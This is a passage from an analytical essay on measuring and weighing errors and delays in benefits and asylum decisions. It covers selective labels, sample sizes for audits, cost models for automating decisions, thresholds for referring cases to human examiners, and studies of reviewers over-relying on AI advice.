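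Agreement does not prove accuracy, though. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that American immigration judges were denying 94% of asylum cases by June 2026. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout the previous five years or so, three quarters had become stricter. If two judges each denied 94% of the same set of cases, they would agree on at least 88% of them, even if they never granted asylum to the same person. Their high consistency score would not show whether they had become more accurate or were now making the same mistakes.

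*Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* (2023) concludes that fixed rules can reduce the differences between applicants' results but cannot eliminate them.

Few researchers have tried to estimate human false grants and false denials separately. In *How Large are the Classification Errors*, Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust estimated that about 20% of people who were eventually awarded American disability benefits were not disabled, and that 60% of those refused were disabled. A statistical rule they built from health indicators made fewer errors than the agency. But their measure of who was disabled relied on applicants' own reports, which may not match the legal definition, so the 60% figure is good evidence that false denials are common but weaker evidence of their exact rate.

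### People whose outcomes nobody sees

When a decision depends on a prediction, a refusal can make it impossible to learn whether the prediction was right. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Asylum decisions are even harder to check, because a country cannot observe what would have happened at home to the people it protects, and it often loses track of those it deports.

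Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a human decision selects which outcomes anyone can observe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains that a program trained on the observed outcomes learns an outcome's likelihood among people whom a human has already judged a certain way, which may differ from its likelihood among everybody. The same problem undermines comparisons between software and staff, because the most interesting cases are those that staff refused and the program would approve, and those cases have no outcome to check.

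Estimating the outcomes of people who were refused from those of similar people who were approved is risky, because staff may have noticed something that the data leave out. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) therefore calculates a range within which the error rate must lie, given a limit on how much that hidden information could matter. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single figure only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded details, whether we see a person's outcome is unrelated to what that outcome is.

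Differences between officials are bad for applicants, but they can help an office estimate how many entitled people it refused without reopening any refusals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences. For example, suppose an office randomly gives 1,000 claims each to two examiners. The strict one approves 600 and the lenient one 700, and careful follow-up finds that 5% of each examiner's approvals were wrong. The lenient examiner therefore approved 665 entitled people and the strict one 570. Since the two caseloads should contain about the same number of entitled people, the strict examiner must have refused at least about 95 of them.

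The most direct way to count false denials is to reopen some refused claims, which the office can do for many benefits. Joan's entitlement, for example, depends on the state of her spine when she applied, and a reviewer can still establish that a few months later. Reopening claims is slow and expensive, and some refused claimants will not reply to letters.

Using appeals instead may cost less, since tribunals already review refused claims. But the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that are changed, is not an error rate, because the people who appeal are not typical of those refused. In the data that Maestas and colleagues used, about 35% of applicants refused at the first stage did not appeal, and their impairments tended to be less severe. Of those who did appeal, three quarters eventually won. Applying that rate to every refusal would be a mistake, and so would assuming that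 everyone who did not appeal was correctly refused.

Tribunals also see different evidence from the original examiner. In another part of the 1982 study, judges who met the claimants allowed more than 60% of a set of claims. Other judges, given the same files without any information from those meetings, allowed 46%. When the researchers also removed the evidence added since the first refusal, the figure fell to 31%. So perhaps half of the judges' approvals depended on information the examiner never saw. Many of those claimants were presumably entitled all along, as Joan is, but a reversal rate doesn't distinguish them from people whose health got worse during the wait. It also doesn't measure false grants, which nobody appeals.

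### How many cases to check

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. A true rate close to 3% is therefore still possible, and in an office that issues 100,000 decisions a year it would mean about 3,000 mistakes. Dividing three by the number of cases checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, so 300 cases without an error would lower the limit to about 1%. The reviewer should also sample refusals and approvals separately. If an office refuses one claim in ten, a random 100 decisions will include only about ten refusals, far too few to reveal much about wrongful refusals.

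Telling two processes apart takes many more cases. Suppose one is wrong 13.2% of the time and the other 10.9%, which is about the gap between manual and automatic decisions in Brazil's benefits system. Reviewers usually want no more than a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of cases needed in each group is then approximately

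(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.132 × 0.868 + 0.109 × 0.891] ÷ (0.132 − 0.109)²

The first bracket reflects the two risks, the second reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last reflects the size of the gap. The formula gives about 3,140, and a standard correction for errors coming in whole numbers raises this to around 3,250. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number. A pilot that compares 200 automated claims with 200 manual ones is almost certainly too small to settle a difference of this size.

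Giving both processes the same cases makes the test fairer and means it needs fewer cases. Suppose that both processes are wrong on 8% of claims, the first alone is wrong on another 5.2%, and the second alone on another 2.9%. The error rates are still 13.2% and 10.9%. Claims that both get right or both get wrong don't show which process is more accurate, and ignoring them removes a lot of random noise. About 1,200 claims, each decided by both processes, would be enough, instead of 3,250 in each of two groups.

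### Mistakes that repeat

If two examiners each miss one misfiled scan in ten, and their errors are independent, together they will miss only one in a hundred. Running a program a second time does not reduce errors in this way, because it gives the same answer. All 160 of the veterans' decisions had the same defect because the same rules had produced them, and the burial program got most transport claims wrong because a rule was missing.

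Because software repeats its errors, a reviewer should read a sample of its decisions differently from a sample of an examiner's. Suppose a program's only error is to refuse everyone whose records are under a maiden name, and these people make up 1% of claimants. A random check of 100 claims has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes one, the reviewer finds a single wrong refusal. That may well be bad luck if an examiner made the mistake, but if software made it, the reviewer should search for every other claim with the same feature, which a database can list in minutes. The inspector general's separate sample of blood pressure cases was a targeted check of this sort, although the reviewers did not conclude that those claims were more prone to error.

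A program's error rate can also change when the program has not. If the share of claimants with records under another name grew from 1% to 5%, this program would be wrong five times as often, and last year's measurement would be out of date.

Staff also share some mistakes because they work from the same manual. In 1976, GAO found the criteria for disability claims vague and sometimes contradictory. If a manual misstates the law, a second examiner who follows it will confirm the first one's error. But people usually apply even a bad rule unevenly, so some claimants escape it, and the differences in outcomes can alert someone to the problem.

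The benefits administration was therefore right that software does not need checks for variation between people, but somebody should read a few of its decisions very closely, because a fault in one is likely to be in thousands. The defect the analyst noticed in April 2020, incomplete evidence lists, was still in every decision the inspector general sampled from 2023 and 2024.

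## Calculating how much error a faster process can justify

An office that has measured its waits and its error rates can calculate how many extra false denials a shorter wait would justify. In *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, Posner (1973) argued that a legal system should minimise the sum of the harm from wrong decisions and the expense of making decisions. He estimated the harm from errors by multiplying the chance of a mistake by the harm it would do. Someone facing deportation should therefore get a full hearing if it would prevent many mistakes, since the mistakes are grave and a hearing is often cheap by comparison. American courts weigh interests similarly when deciding what procedure the government owes someone.

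Posner also weighed the harms of delay against its benefits. Delay makes errors more likely because evidence decays, but it saves money on judges, so deciding whether a wait is too long requires comparing the two effects.

### The harm to an entitled applicant

The calculation below covers people who are entitled to what they apply for. It uses six quantities:

- T is the wait for a decision, in months.
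- w is the harm from each month of waiting.
- a is the false-denial rate, the share of entitled applicants whom the office refuses.
- c is the share of false denials that somebody corrects on appeal.
- L is the number of extra months a correction takes.
- D is the total harm of a false denial that nobody corrects, including the wait before it.

Most entitled applicants wait T months and get their money, which costs them wT. Some receive a refusal, appeal and win, and so wait T + L months. The rest never get what they are due and suffer D. The expected harm is the average of the three, weighted by how likely each is:

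(1 − a)wT + a[c·w(T + L) + (1 − c)D]

Suppose staff take 8 months to decide a claim and wrongly refuse 10% of entitled applicants. Appeals correct a fifth of these refusals and take a further 12 months. If each month of waiting counts as 1 unit of harm and an uncorrected refusal counts as 60, the same as five years of waiting, the expected harm per entitled applicant is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 60) = 12.4 units.

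Software that decides in one month has an expected harm of 1 + 49.6a, where a is the rate of false denials. If it were wrong as often as the staff, its expected harm would be about 6, less than half the staff's 12.4. Each extra percentage point of false denials adds about half a unit, so the software does as much expected harm as the staff when a reaches 23%, the break-even error rate.

So saving seven months justifies 13 extra percentage points of false denials, or just under two points a month. The Americans in the survey by Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan would have accepted more than ten points to save one month. Their answers imply that a false denial is only about as bad as waiting ten months, perhaps because they assumed that someone would correct it.

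### Better appeals and graver mistakes

| Situation | Harm with staff | Harm with software at a 10% error rate | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12.4 | 6.0 | 23% |
| Appeals correct 64% of false denials, in 3 months | 10.1 | 3.3 | 39% |
| Original appeals, but D is 600 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 11% |

The share of false denials that appeals correct, c, depends on how many people appeal and how many of them win. If entitled people win 80% of their appeals, c is 0.2 when a quarter of those denied appeal and 0.64 when four fifths do. Better appeals reduce the average harm from each mistake, so the same saving in time can justify more mistakes. Better appeals also reduce the harm from staff errors, and an office could improve its appeals process without buying software.

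The 39% break-even rate is too high because it relies on the tribunal correcting mistakes in three months. At that rate, about 31% of entitled applicants would appeal, compared with 8% under the staff process. A tribunal that suddenly received four times as many appeals would take longer than three months to correct mistakes, so L would rise and the break-even rate would fall.

The last row could describe an asylum claim, where refusal may mean deportation to danger. Saving seven months justifies just over one extra percentage point of false denials, so the software has to be almost as accurate as the staff. Cutting the staff's error rate from 10% to 8.5% would do slightly more good than cutting the wait from eight months to one.

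### Adding false grants

If a share e of all applicants is entitled, g is the share of the others whom the office wrongly approves, and G is the harm of each false grant, the expected harm per applicant becomes

e × (harm to an entitled applicant) + (1 − e) × g × G

Suppose 70% of applicants are entitled and a false grant does as much harm as ten months of waiting. If staff wrongly approve 10% of applicants who aren't entitled and software approves 20%, the software's break-even false-denial rate drops only from 23% to 22%. But if a false grant does as much harm as 200 months of waiting, because it might admit a dangerous person to the country, the break-even rate is 6%, and the software would have to deny fewer entitled people than the staff do.

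With the lower figure for G, approving everyone after a month would look even better. For 1,000 applicants, the total harm would be 3,700, compared with 8,980 under the staff process. But this calculation wrongly assumes that the number of applicants would stay the same. If an office stopped checking, more people who were not entitled would apply, and the advantage would disappear once their number rose from 300 to about 830. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, makes this point about legal decisions in general. The simplest way to minimise errors in adjudication is to stop adjudicating, so anyone who designs a system has to consider how people will respond to it and which cases will enter it, as well as the cases it decides.

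### Waits and error rates affect each other

The formula treats the wait and the error rate as independent, but in a busy office they are connected. An examiner who spends another day on Joan's file is more likely to find her scan, but everybody behind Joan in the queue waits another day.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models the trade-off between accuracy and delay for a service that can run a series of imperfect tests on each customer. The best policy is to keep testing while the answer is sufficiently uncertain, and to tolerate more uncertainty as the queue grows. In some cases the service should give a customer a classification that contradicts the test results, which may minimise total cost but would be hard to defend to the customer.

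People are poor at adjusting how long they check a case to the length of the queue. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports laboratory experiments in which participants stopped checking too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long, so accuracy was lower and congestion costs were higher than necessary. If examiners behave the same way, an office could reduce both errors and delays by changing when they stop checking, before it considers any software.

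Software can also shorten the average case and still lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that this happens when most cases become quicker but a few come back with expensive mistakes. In their model, the average wait before staff start on a case is

λq ÷ 2(1 − λm)

where λ is the number of cases arriving each day, m is the average staff time per case in days, and q is the average of the squared times. Squaring gives very long cases a large influence.

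Suppose every case takes one day by hand. With software, staff spend half a day checking each case, but 4% of cases later need ten days of repairs. The average time per case falls from 1 day to 0.9, while q, the average squared time per case, rises from 1 to 4.65. If an average of 0.8 cases arrive each day, the average wait rises from 2 days to 6.6, because each long repair delays every case behind it. If 0.99 cases arrive each day, the manual process is close to overload, and the same software cuts the average wait from about 50 days to 21.

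Bartolucci and Vivo also find that overloaded reviewers have good reason to check fewer of the software's outputs, since every check delays other cases. More mistakes would then get through when the queue is longest. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) suggests that staff accuracy may also decline as a backlog grows, but leaves the question to later research. An office should therefore measure T and a together, at the workload it expects to have. A pilot with a light caseload could make both look better than they will be.

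### Working with uncertain numbers

Nobody knows D to within a few months, and few offices know their own false-denial rate. The practical solution is to try a low and a high value for each input and see whether the decision changes. The table shows the original example with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Low value | Break-even | High value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of an uncorrected denial | 24 | 41% | 120 | 17% |
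| Staff's false-denial rate | 5% | 19% | 20% | 32% |
| Wait with software | 1 month | 23% | 4 months | 18% |
| Share of false denials corrected | 10% | 22% | 40% | 26% |

The break-even rate is about 9% if every input takes the value least favourable to software, and 53% if every input takes the most favourable. Software that wrongly refuses 6% of entitled applicants is therefore better than the staff across the whole range, so the office does not need to settle the exact inputs. If the software wrongly refuses 25%, the choice depends mainly on D and the staff's accuracy. Measuring the share of successful appeals more precisely would help much less.

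### When to test first

Testing the software before adopting it keeps people waiting. In health economics, the value of perfect information is the most a health system should pay to remove all uncertainty from a decision. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* explains that this value depends on the probability that today's choice is wrong and on the consequences if it is. A test that could not change the decision has no value.

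Suppose the choice between staff and software will stand for three years. A six-month test would reveal the software's true false-denial rate while staff decided every claim. Before the test, the office considers two rates equally likely. The table shows the total harm avoided over three years, in months of waiting, for each entitled person who applies per month. It leaves out the cost of running the test.

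| Possible false-denial rates | Adopt now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 15% | 232 | 193 |
| 10% or 25% | 98 | 97 |
| 15% or 30% | 9 | 59 |

In the top row, both rates are below 23%, so the test only adds six months of delay. In the bottom row, the possible gain and loss nearly cancel out, and testing first is far better because the office can reject the software if it is bad. In the middle row, the software may well turn out to be worse than the staff, but the test is still not worth the delay because the possible gain is over six times the possible loss.

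*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies the same reasoning to medical trials. It recommends collecting more data only if the expected benefit of doing so exceeds the benefit of deciding now plus the cost of the data. The calculation includes outcomes for patients outside the trial while it runs.

An office could also adopt the software immediately, keep checking it and withdraw it if the results are poor. That avoids the six months of delay but harms anyone the software wrongly refuses in the meantime. This may be a reasonable risk for a benefit that can be paid retroactively, provided the office reopens the refusals. It would be reckless for deportations, which nobody can reliably undo.

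Waiting for better information about individual applicants can also do harm, because the people in most danger may be gone by the time the information arrives. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) studied a planner who observes people over time and has to decide when to help them. Predictions about each person improve with time, but the ranking of those who remain can get worse, because the people at highest risk, who were the easiest to identify, drop out first.

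For example, take 100 tenants who each have a 30% chance of eviction every month and another 100 whose chance is 2%. A planner with 100 grants who acts immediately on a crude prediction might reach 70 of the high-risk tenants. After three months the planner may be able to tell the two groups apart perfectly, but only about 34 high-risk tenants will still have their homes. Shirali and colleagues find that the case for acting early is stronger when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

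### Who bears the extra errors

A total can hide a large transfer of harm from some people to others. Out of 1,000 entitled applicants in the original example, staff wrongly refuse 100, and 80 of them never get what they are due. At the break-even rate of 23%, software wrongly refuses 230, and 184 of them never get what they are due. The total harm is the same, but 104 more people permanently lose a benefit so that most of the others can be paid seven months sooner.

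An office can partly address this problem by publishing those numbers beside the total and giving severe harms extra weight. If it counts an uncorrected denial as twice as bad, the break-even rate falls to 17%. There is also a reasonable argument for accepting some extra losers. If all applicants faced the same risks and did not know who would be unlucky, each could prefer the faster process, much as patients accept a drug with rare side effects.

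Applicants face different risks, though. Suppose the software's overall false-denial rate is 10%, but it denies everyone whose medical records are under a maiden name. The average entitled applicant's expected harm falls from 12.4 to 6, while Joan's rises to over 50. The office should therefore calculate the harm separately for each group it can identify, although this won't protect groups that nobody has thought to look for. It should not treat a gain for the majority as sufficient reason to use the software on a group that does worse.

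Wrongful refusals do more damage when every office refuses the same people. If four offices share a program that wrongly refuses 10% of entitled people, all four may refuse the same tenth. D should then be higher, because someone refused at one office can't get approved at another.

The evidence for this effect comes mostly from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that employers who relied on the same vendor's algorithm rejected the same applicants more often than independent decisions would explain. In simulations for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to screen applicants, and about 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm. If each firm had picked a quarter of the applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so 20% is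 not an error rate. But it suggests that buying different models is a weak safeguard, because their judgements are correlated too.

### A right to a correct decision

If Joan is legally entitled to a benefit, it seems wrong to refuse her because other people will be paid sooner. A court would not accept that as a reason for ruling against her. On this view, an office may not justify wrongly refusing one person by helping others.

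In *A Matter of Principle*, Dworkin (1985) considers the same problem in criminal trials. Juries of 25 might convict fewer innocent people than juries of twelve, but they would cost far more. Dworkin denies that innocent people have a right to the most accurate trial possible, which would prevent a government from spending money on better roads as long as more spending on trials could prevent a mistake. He also rejects setting procedures by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it would count only what he calls bare harm, the suffering that a punishment causes. Someone punished unjustly also suffers a moral harm, which exists even if nobody discovers the mistake.

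He answers that people have a right to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight and weigh it consistently across cases. He extends this to civil disputes, where the moral harm may be smaller. The right sets a minimum level of protection that the government must provide even when the public as a whole would gain from less.

Raising D to include the injustice would not satisfy Dworkin, because a large enough saving in time could still outweigh it. An office that accepts his argument needs a maximum error rate as well as a break-even rate, and must reject software that exceeds either. The demand for consistency also means that a government that tolerates 5% false denials for one pension would need a good reason to tolerate 20% for a similar one.

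But people with a right to a benefit can also object to waiting for it, so a slow office cannot claim to respect that right better than a faster one that makes more errors. The exchange is also fairer than in the jury example, because the people exposed to the extra errors also get the shorter wait. In the jury example, defendants bear the risk and taxpayers get the savings.

This defence weakens once an office knows about a specific fault. Dworkin thinks an accidental wrongful conviction is less bad than framing somebody, partly because the rules exposed everyone to a similar risk when the community adopted them. By the same reasoning, a program's unexpected errors on people with records under another name are accidents, but an office that discovers the fault and keeps using the program on those people is choosing to make them bear the errors.

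### Harms without a common unit

Posner's method works only if someone can, in principle, put a value on each consequence. It is far from obvious that a refugee's deportation and a cleaner's unpaid rent can be measured on the same scale, and the figure of 60 in the example looks more precise than any estimate an official could make.

The office can avoid choosing a figure for D by calculating the value at which the two processes do equal harm. Suppose tests show that the software wrongly refuses 15% of entitled applicants and the staff 10%, with the other inputs as before. That value is then about 159, so officials have to decide only whether an uncorrected denial is worse than 13 years of waiting. It plainly is if the applicant would be deported to a country where they may be killed, and plainly isn't if they would lose a small grant that they can apply for again next year.

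Joan is 54. If her benefit would be paid until she is 67, an uncorrected denial costs her 13 years of payments. A month of waiting costs her less than a month of payments, because she gets back pay if she wins. Her D is therefore probably above 159, which favours the staff. For the same reason, a D of 60 is probably too low for any long-term pension, unless most people who are wrongly refused win a new claim within a few years.

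The harm from delay may not accumulate evenly, either. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) compares the Canadian government's assessment of its visa-sorting software with Reddit posts by applicants. The assessment describes refusals as reversible and the effect on people's rights as little or none, while applicants write about weddings, pregnancies and university terms. Someone who needs a visa for a June wedding may lose nothing if it arrives in May, but almost everything if it arrives in July. Reddit users are not a representative sample, but deadlines like these are common enough that an office should ask about them before it settles on a constant w.

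### More staff or simpler rules

Comparing the software only with the existing backlog may overstate its benefit. If the office hired enough examiners to cut the wait from eight months to three, with the same 10% error rate, the expected harm would fall from 12.4 to 7.8. Compared with that alternative, the software's break-even rate is 14% instead of 23%. A program with a 15% false-denial rate would be clearly better than the current office but slightly worse than a well-staffed one.

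At a 15% error rate, the software does 0.64 units more harm per entitled applicant than the larger staff of examiners, where one unit is the harm from a month of waiting. If the examiners cost $350 more per entitled applicant, they are the better choice only when avoiding a month of waiting is worth more than about $550. That seems likely for somebody who is due $1,500 a month and is close to losing her home.

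The patent system offers some evidence that governments spend too little on first decisions. Frakes and Wasserman's *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* concluded that giving American examiners more time for each application would save more in later disputes than it cost. According to a review at Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, they estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million. People wrongly refused benefits can rarely afford long lawsuits, so a benefits office might save much less of its own budget by taking more time, even if it prevented just as much harm.

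Hiring more staff may not shorten waits for long. Posner compares adding judges to building a motorway, which attracts new drivers until it is congested again. Shorter waits may bring more people to court who would otherwise have settled or gone to arbitration, but the same applies if software shortens the waits. For benefits, some of the new applicants will be people who were entitled all along but were put off by the wait.

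A calculation per applicant leaves out entitled people who never apply, though simpler rules can help them too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entitled people never apply because the form is too difficult. If each suffers the full 60 units of harm, their total is 12,000, more than the 9,920 suffered by the 800 who do apply. A simpler form that persuaded half of the 200 to claim would prevent about 4,800 units, even with the existing staff and their eight-month wait. Software as accurate as the staff would prevent about 5,200.

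Simplifying the rules usually means checking less. *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits* models a benefit's complexity as a by-product of screening, which can direct money more accurately but also deters eligible people. Even the best programmes in the model remain complex. Some entitled people still don't apply, and some decisions are still wrong. This is a reason to limit simplification, but existing forms may still be more complex than they should be.

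A cruder rule doesn't always produce more mistakes. Posner gives the example of judges who hold a railway liable for crop fires if its engines lack the best available spark arrester. The rule is sometimes wrong, but judges might be wrong more often if they had to work out the ideal precautions in each case. Similarly, an office that accepted a surgeon's letter as proof of a spinal injury would approve a few people it should refuse, but it would also have paid Joan without a person or program having to find her scan.

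## Deciding which cases go to a machine and which to a person

An office can let software decide some claims and pass the rest to staff. It should choose which claims to automate by weighing the consequences of delay against those of error.

The rule for dividing cases between a machine and a person comes from research on pattern recognition. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on programs that may decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. In the simplest version, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a program choosing between yes and no should decline whenever the probability of yes lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the program answers yes when that probability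 is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and leaves the cases in between to a person.

Chow's rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. It also assumes that whoever takes over is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. A benefits office needs to weigh each kind of mistake separately and count the delay a referral causes.

### The cost of approving, refusing and referring

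Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that an applicant is eligible. Suppose for now that the estimate is calibrated, which means that of all the applicants given a probability of 80%, 80% really are eligible. Suppose too that a human reviewer always reaches the right answer, but adds seven months to the wait and uses staff time worth 1 unit, where a unit is the harm an entitled person suffers from a month of waiting. A false grant costs 20 units. A false denial costs 50, which is about what each one added in the earlier example, after allowing for appeals. The expected costs are:

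- Approve automatically: 20(1 − p)
- Refuse automatically: 50p
- Refer to a person: 7p + 1

The loss from waiting is multiplied by p because waiting harms only people who are entitled. Approving has a lower expected loss than referring when 20(1 − p) is less than 7p + 1, or when p is above 19/27 (about 0.70). Refusing has a lower expected loss than referring when 50p is less than 7p + 1, or when p is below 1/43 (about 0.02). Cases with p between these two thresholds should go to a person.

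It may seem lax to approve a claim that has a 30% chance of being ineligible. But if the office referred 100 such claims, 70 entitled people would each wait seven more months so that staff could stop 30 false grants. The thresholds move when the costs change:

| Situation | Approve automatically above | Refuse automatically below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | 2.3% |
| A false grant costs 200 | 96% | 2.3% |
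| A false denial costs 500 | 70% | 0.2% |
| Review adds one month instead of seven | 90% | 2.0% |
| Staff time costs 5 units per case | 56% | 12% |

The fourth row shows that hiring more examiners and using stricter software complement each other, because when review is quick, sending a doubtful case to a person adds little delay.

### Why many systems only approve

In the original example, automatic approval requires about a 70% probability that the applicant is eligible, and automatic refusal requires almost a 98% probability that they are not. Automatic refusal also saves much less, because refusing somebody who is certainly ineligible saves only the staff time, while approving somebody who is certainly eligible saves 8 units (seven months of waiting plus the staff time). An office that bans automatic refusals therefore gives up at most 1 unit per case, and its software cannot make the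 worse mistake of refusing somebody who is eligible. The program for veterans' survivors follows this approach, as does the part of Canada's visa system that decides eligibility.

Refusals are also harder to check than approvals. To justify refusing people automatically, an office has to know that fewer than about 2% of them are entitled. If it reopened 50 refusals and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 5% or 6%. The office can check an approval threshold of 70% with much less precise measurement.

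The case for approve-only automation is weaker when staff time is scarce. In an office with a long backlog, an hour spent on a hopeless claim delays everybody behind it. In the last row of the table, this delay raises the weight given to staff time to 5 units. To minimize total harm, the software should then refuse people with up to an 11% chance of being eligible. But one in nine people at that threshold would be entitled, so an office with a maximum error rate might have to rule this out. Approve-only automation also makes little sense where a false grant is worse than a false refusal, as it may be for a security clearance.

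### When the probability is wrong

Suppose the software is overconfident and estimates an 80% chance of eligibility for a batch of claims of which only 60% are eligible. It will approve them all, with an expected loss of 8 units per claim, compared with 5.2 if it had referred them to a person. If it estimates a 1% chance for claims of which 10% are eligible, it will refuse them all, with an expected loss of 5 units per claim, compared with 1.7 for referral. The office would be slow to discover either problem, because people wrongly approved don't complain and many people wrongly refused don't appeal.

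Software can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about a particular group. Say it gives each of 10,000 applicants a 1% probability of being eligible, and 100 of them are, as predicted. If 80 of the 10,000 have medical records under another name, and 60 of those 80 are eligible, the true probability for that group is 75%. The software would still give Joan a 1% probability and refuse her claim, and a chart of its overall calibration would look perfect.

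Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where eligible and ineligible applicants look alike in the data, from unfamiliar ones, which are unlike anything the software has learned from. A confidence score can be a reasonable guide to ambiguity, but the software may be both confident and wrong about an unfamiliar case. One remedy they describe is a separate filter that checks each case before the software decides it. An office could use such a filter to refer any file that is unlike past files or lacks an expected document, whatever probability the software would have given. This filter would have sent Joan's claim to an examiner.

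The quality of a system's confidence scores can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An office choosing between two products should ask how much review each would need, because it can't tell this from their accuracy alone.

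### When the reviewer is wrong too

Human reviewers make mistakes, so the cost of referral should include them, as it does in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022). If staff wrongly refuse 10% of entitled applicants and wrongly approve 10% of the others, the cost of a referral rises from 7p + 1 to 10p + 3. The software should then approve when p is above 57% and refuse when it is below 7.5%. It should decide more cases itself when staff are less accurate, because a seven-month wait is less worthwhile if the decision may also be wrong.

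This calculation assumes that staff are as accurate on the cases they receive as on cases in general, which is doubtful because the software handles the easy ones.

### The people left in the queue

Approve-only automation cannot refuse anybody, but it can still hurt people by lengthening the wait for those it doesn't approve. Suppose software approves 40% of claims, and these used to take up 20% of the examiners' time. A manager who sees 40% fewer claims might cut the staff from 100 to 60. The remaining claims need 80 examiners, so the queue will grow every month, and the people in it may end up waiting longer than they did before the office bought the software.

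The people whose cases are referred to a human are likely to include many with unusual circumstances, because programs are often less sure about whatever they have seen least. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for deciding when a program should refer a case. On a set of chest X-rays in which collapsed lungs were rare, the methods referred between 38% and 48% of the images showing a collapsed lung when set to refer about 10% of all images. At a benefits office, people with rare illnesses or irregular work could wait months for money that others receive in a day, even if all of them are eventually approved.

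Applicants whose claims are referred to a person may meet a more suspicious examiner. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants are entitled, and that software approves 500, including 490 of the entitled. Only 210 of the remaining 500 are entitled, so an examiner who was used to 70% of claims being good now sees 42%. The examiner could naturally start to treat a referral as a sign that something is wrong with the claim, when the software may have referred it only because the file was unusual.

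The effect of a lopsided pile on reviewers is hard to predict. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, and varied the mix. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, 62% when 90% were, and 79% when 10% were. After a long run of identical answers, people in the lopsided groups were more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. If examiners did the same with a pile of mostly ineligible claims, they would make more false grants. Research on airport screening and mammograms suggests the opposite error, since people there tend to miss the rare item, which in this pile would be the entitled applicant.

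Deciding benefits claims is very different from sorting galaxies after a dozen examples and a short practice, with no feedback, so the experiment can't show which of these would happen. It is still a reason to measure examiners' accuracy on the referred cases instead of relying on a figure from before the software was introduced. An office could also hide the software's probability from the examiner and mix in a few claims that the software would have approved, although those claimants would have to wait.

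### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Referral sends a case to a person who decides it. Many offices instead have a person check a recommendation made by the software. The reviewer can accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance and under-reliance.

Both happened in an experiment with people who do related work, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs in social services*). Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. A randomly chosen 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

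| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot's suggestions helped caseworkers a great deal on average, but the caseworkers were poor at judging which ones to accept. On easy questions, 75% of caseworkers answered correctly without a suggestion, but only about 30% did when the suggestion was wrong. Caseworkers with the better chatbots would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. Their opinions of the chatbot's accuracy bore almost no relation to its true accuracy. The suggestions also saved almost no time, with a median of 37 seconds per question compared with 38 without them.

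The researchers had asked the caseworkers, who advise applicants and don't decide claims, not to look anything up. An examiner who could consult the manual might catch more.

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better with the AI overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct judgement after the AI gave wrong advice. A time limit on half of the images did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced participants relied on it less.

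Reviewers seem no better at noticing unfair advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with help from an AI designed to be either fair or discriminatory. The professionals followed its advice in 55% of cases, whichever kind they had. A reviewer who sees one application at a time has little chance of spotting discrimination, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. An office would do better to look for it in the data.

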